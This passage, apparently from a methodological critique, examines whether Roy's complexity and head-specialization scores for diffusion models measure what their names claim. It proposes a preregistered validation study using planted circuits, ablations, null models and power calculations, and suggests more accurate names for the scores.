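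Some of the labels conflict. In a passage on which circuits transfer between datasets, Roy describes head 7 as an edge detector, head 5 as semantic and head 2 as a texture head. In a passage on when heads are active, Roy suggests that heads 5 and 7 have auxiliary or stabilizing roles and that head 2 is general-purpose. The model has at least 40 heads, eight in each attention block, so the same number may refer to different heads in the two passages, but readers have no way to check this.

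Better methods were available. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes activation patching (swapping activations between prompts) as a common way to identify layer specialization in diffusion models. *Head Pursuit* (2025) ranks attention heads in language and vision-language models by how well a concept explains each head's output, then rescales or inverts a few of them. These edits changed what the models generated in targeted ways, which is the kind of evidence that would support a functional label.

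Roy's closest approach to an independent test is a correlation between each head's entropy and the timestep at which the head is most active, which was 0.08 (p = 0.85). Roy concludes that specialization has several dimensions, and describes the differences in timing as "converging evidence" for it, but the two measures don't agree. The result isn't evidence against the score either. With eight heads, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7 (calculated here), and specialization doesn't imply that specialized heads should be active earlier or later than others. The test could not have failed if a strong correlation would have supported specialization and a weak one shows that it has several dimensions.

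### A study that could settle the question

A better study could adapt the test suggested for circuit size, in which tasks differ only in their number of steps and the models do all of them equally well. Researchers could train small diffusion models on artificial pictures in which the position of one shape determines the colour of a second, that colour determines the size of a third, and so on, in chains of two, four or eight steps. The pictures should look equally complicated at every chain length. Researchers could check this with effective rank, which *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* proposes as a measure of image complexity.

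The study needs two Campbell and Fiske matrices. The first two constructs below are for comparing networks, and the last two for comparing heads:

| Construct | Recording | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit complexity | Roy's score, averaged over layers | Edges in the smallest faithful circuit found |
| Sensitivity to weights | Fisher information | Rise in error after adding noise to the weights |
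| Head specialization | Roy's score, with the correct maximum | Extra damage to one feature of the image when the head is ablated |
| Head importance | Size of the head's output | Total damage when the head is ablated |

Counting edges looks feasible. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces candidate circuits in diffusion transformers and tests them by intervention, for example on object placement and style. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska et al., 2026) searches for edges in vision transformers. Both methods would need adapting to a U-Net. Researchers should also run several searches per network, since single searches are unstable.

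A validation should test the complexity score both as published and with each layer's activations first divided by their standard deviation. The normalized version doesn't depend on activation size and might be a useful measure.

Researchers could train networks to contain planted circuits of known sizes. For specialization, they could compare networks that have one planted function per head with networks that have several per head.

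**Null models.** The null for complexity would be networks with random weights, rescaled so that each layer's activations are as large as in a trained network. The null for the functional labels would be the same labels shuffled among heads with similar entropy and the same grid size.

Lengthening the chain changes the property that complexity is supposed to measure, while rescaling the main path changes only activation size. Researchers can also make attention narrower or broader without retraining by changing the factor that multiplies the raw attention scores. Jin and colleagues did this to adapt Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to new image sizes. At 224 × 224 pixels, the change improved FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 74.6 to 41.9. Because this manipulation changes the specialization score directly, researchers can test whether the selective damage from ablation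 changes with it. Karras and colleagues' method keeps activations the same size throughout training, but it also improved FID from 6.96 to 3.75, so it changes more than size.

If ratios between datasets vary as much as Roy found, about 16 seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.4%, and about 40 would give the same chance of detecting one of 5% (calculated here). Researchers should also analyse every network twice, with fresh images.

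The researchers should publish their predictions before training the networks, along with the results that would count against each name:

| Prediction | Result that would count against the name |
|---|---|
| Complexity rises with the number of steps | It stays flat or falls while edge counts rise |
| Complexity correlates more strongly with edge count than with Fisher information | The opposite |
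| Complexity is higher in trained networks than in random ones with equally large activations | No difference |
| Heads with one planted function score higher on specialization than heads with several | No difference, or the opposite |
| Specialization predicts selective damage better than total damage | The opposite |
| Ablating "edge detection" heads harms edges more than textures | No more than with shuffled labels |

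If the edge counts don't rise with the number of steps either, the tasks or the circuit search may be at fault, and the study couldn't show whether the complexity score measures complexity. The planted circuits would help identify the cause, because their sizes are known.

### Names that fit the present evidence

Until someone runs such a study, "sparsity-weighted activation size" would be a better name for the complexity score. It describes what the formula computes and fits the correlations with Fisher information and gradient norm. The specialization score could be called "normalized attention focus" once someone recomputes its values with a stated logarithm base and number of positions. Present evidence shows only that the heads labelled "edge detection" and "texture analysis" have similar attention entropy.
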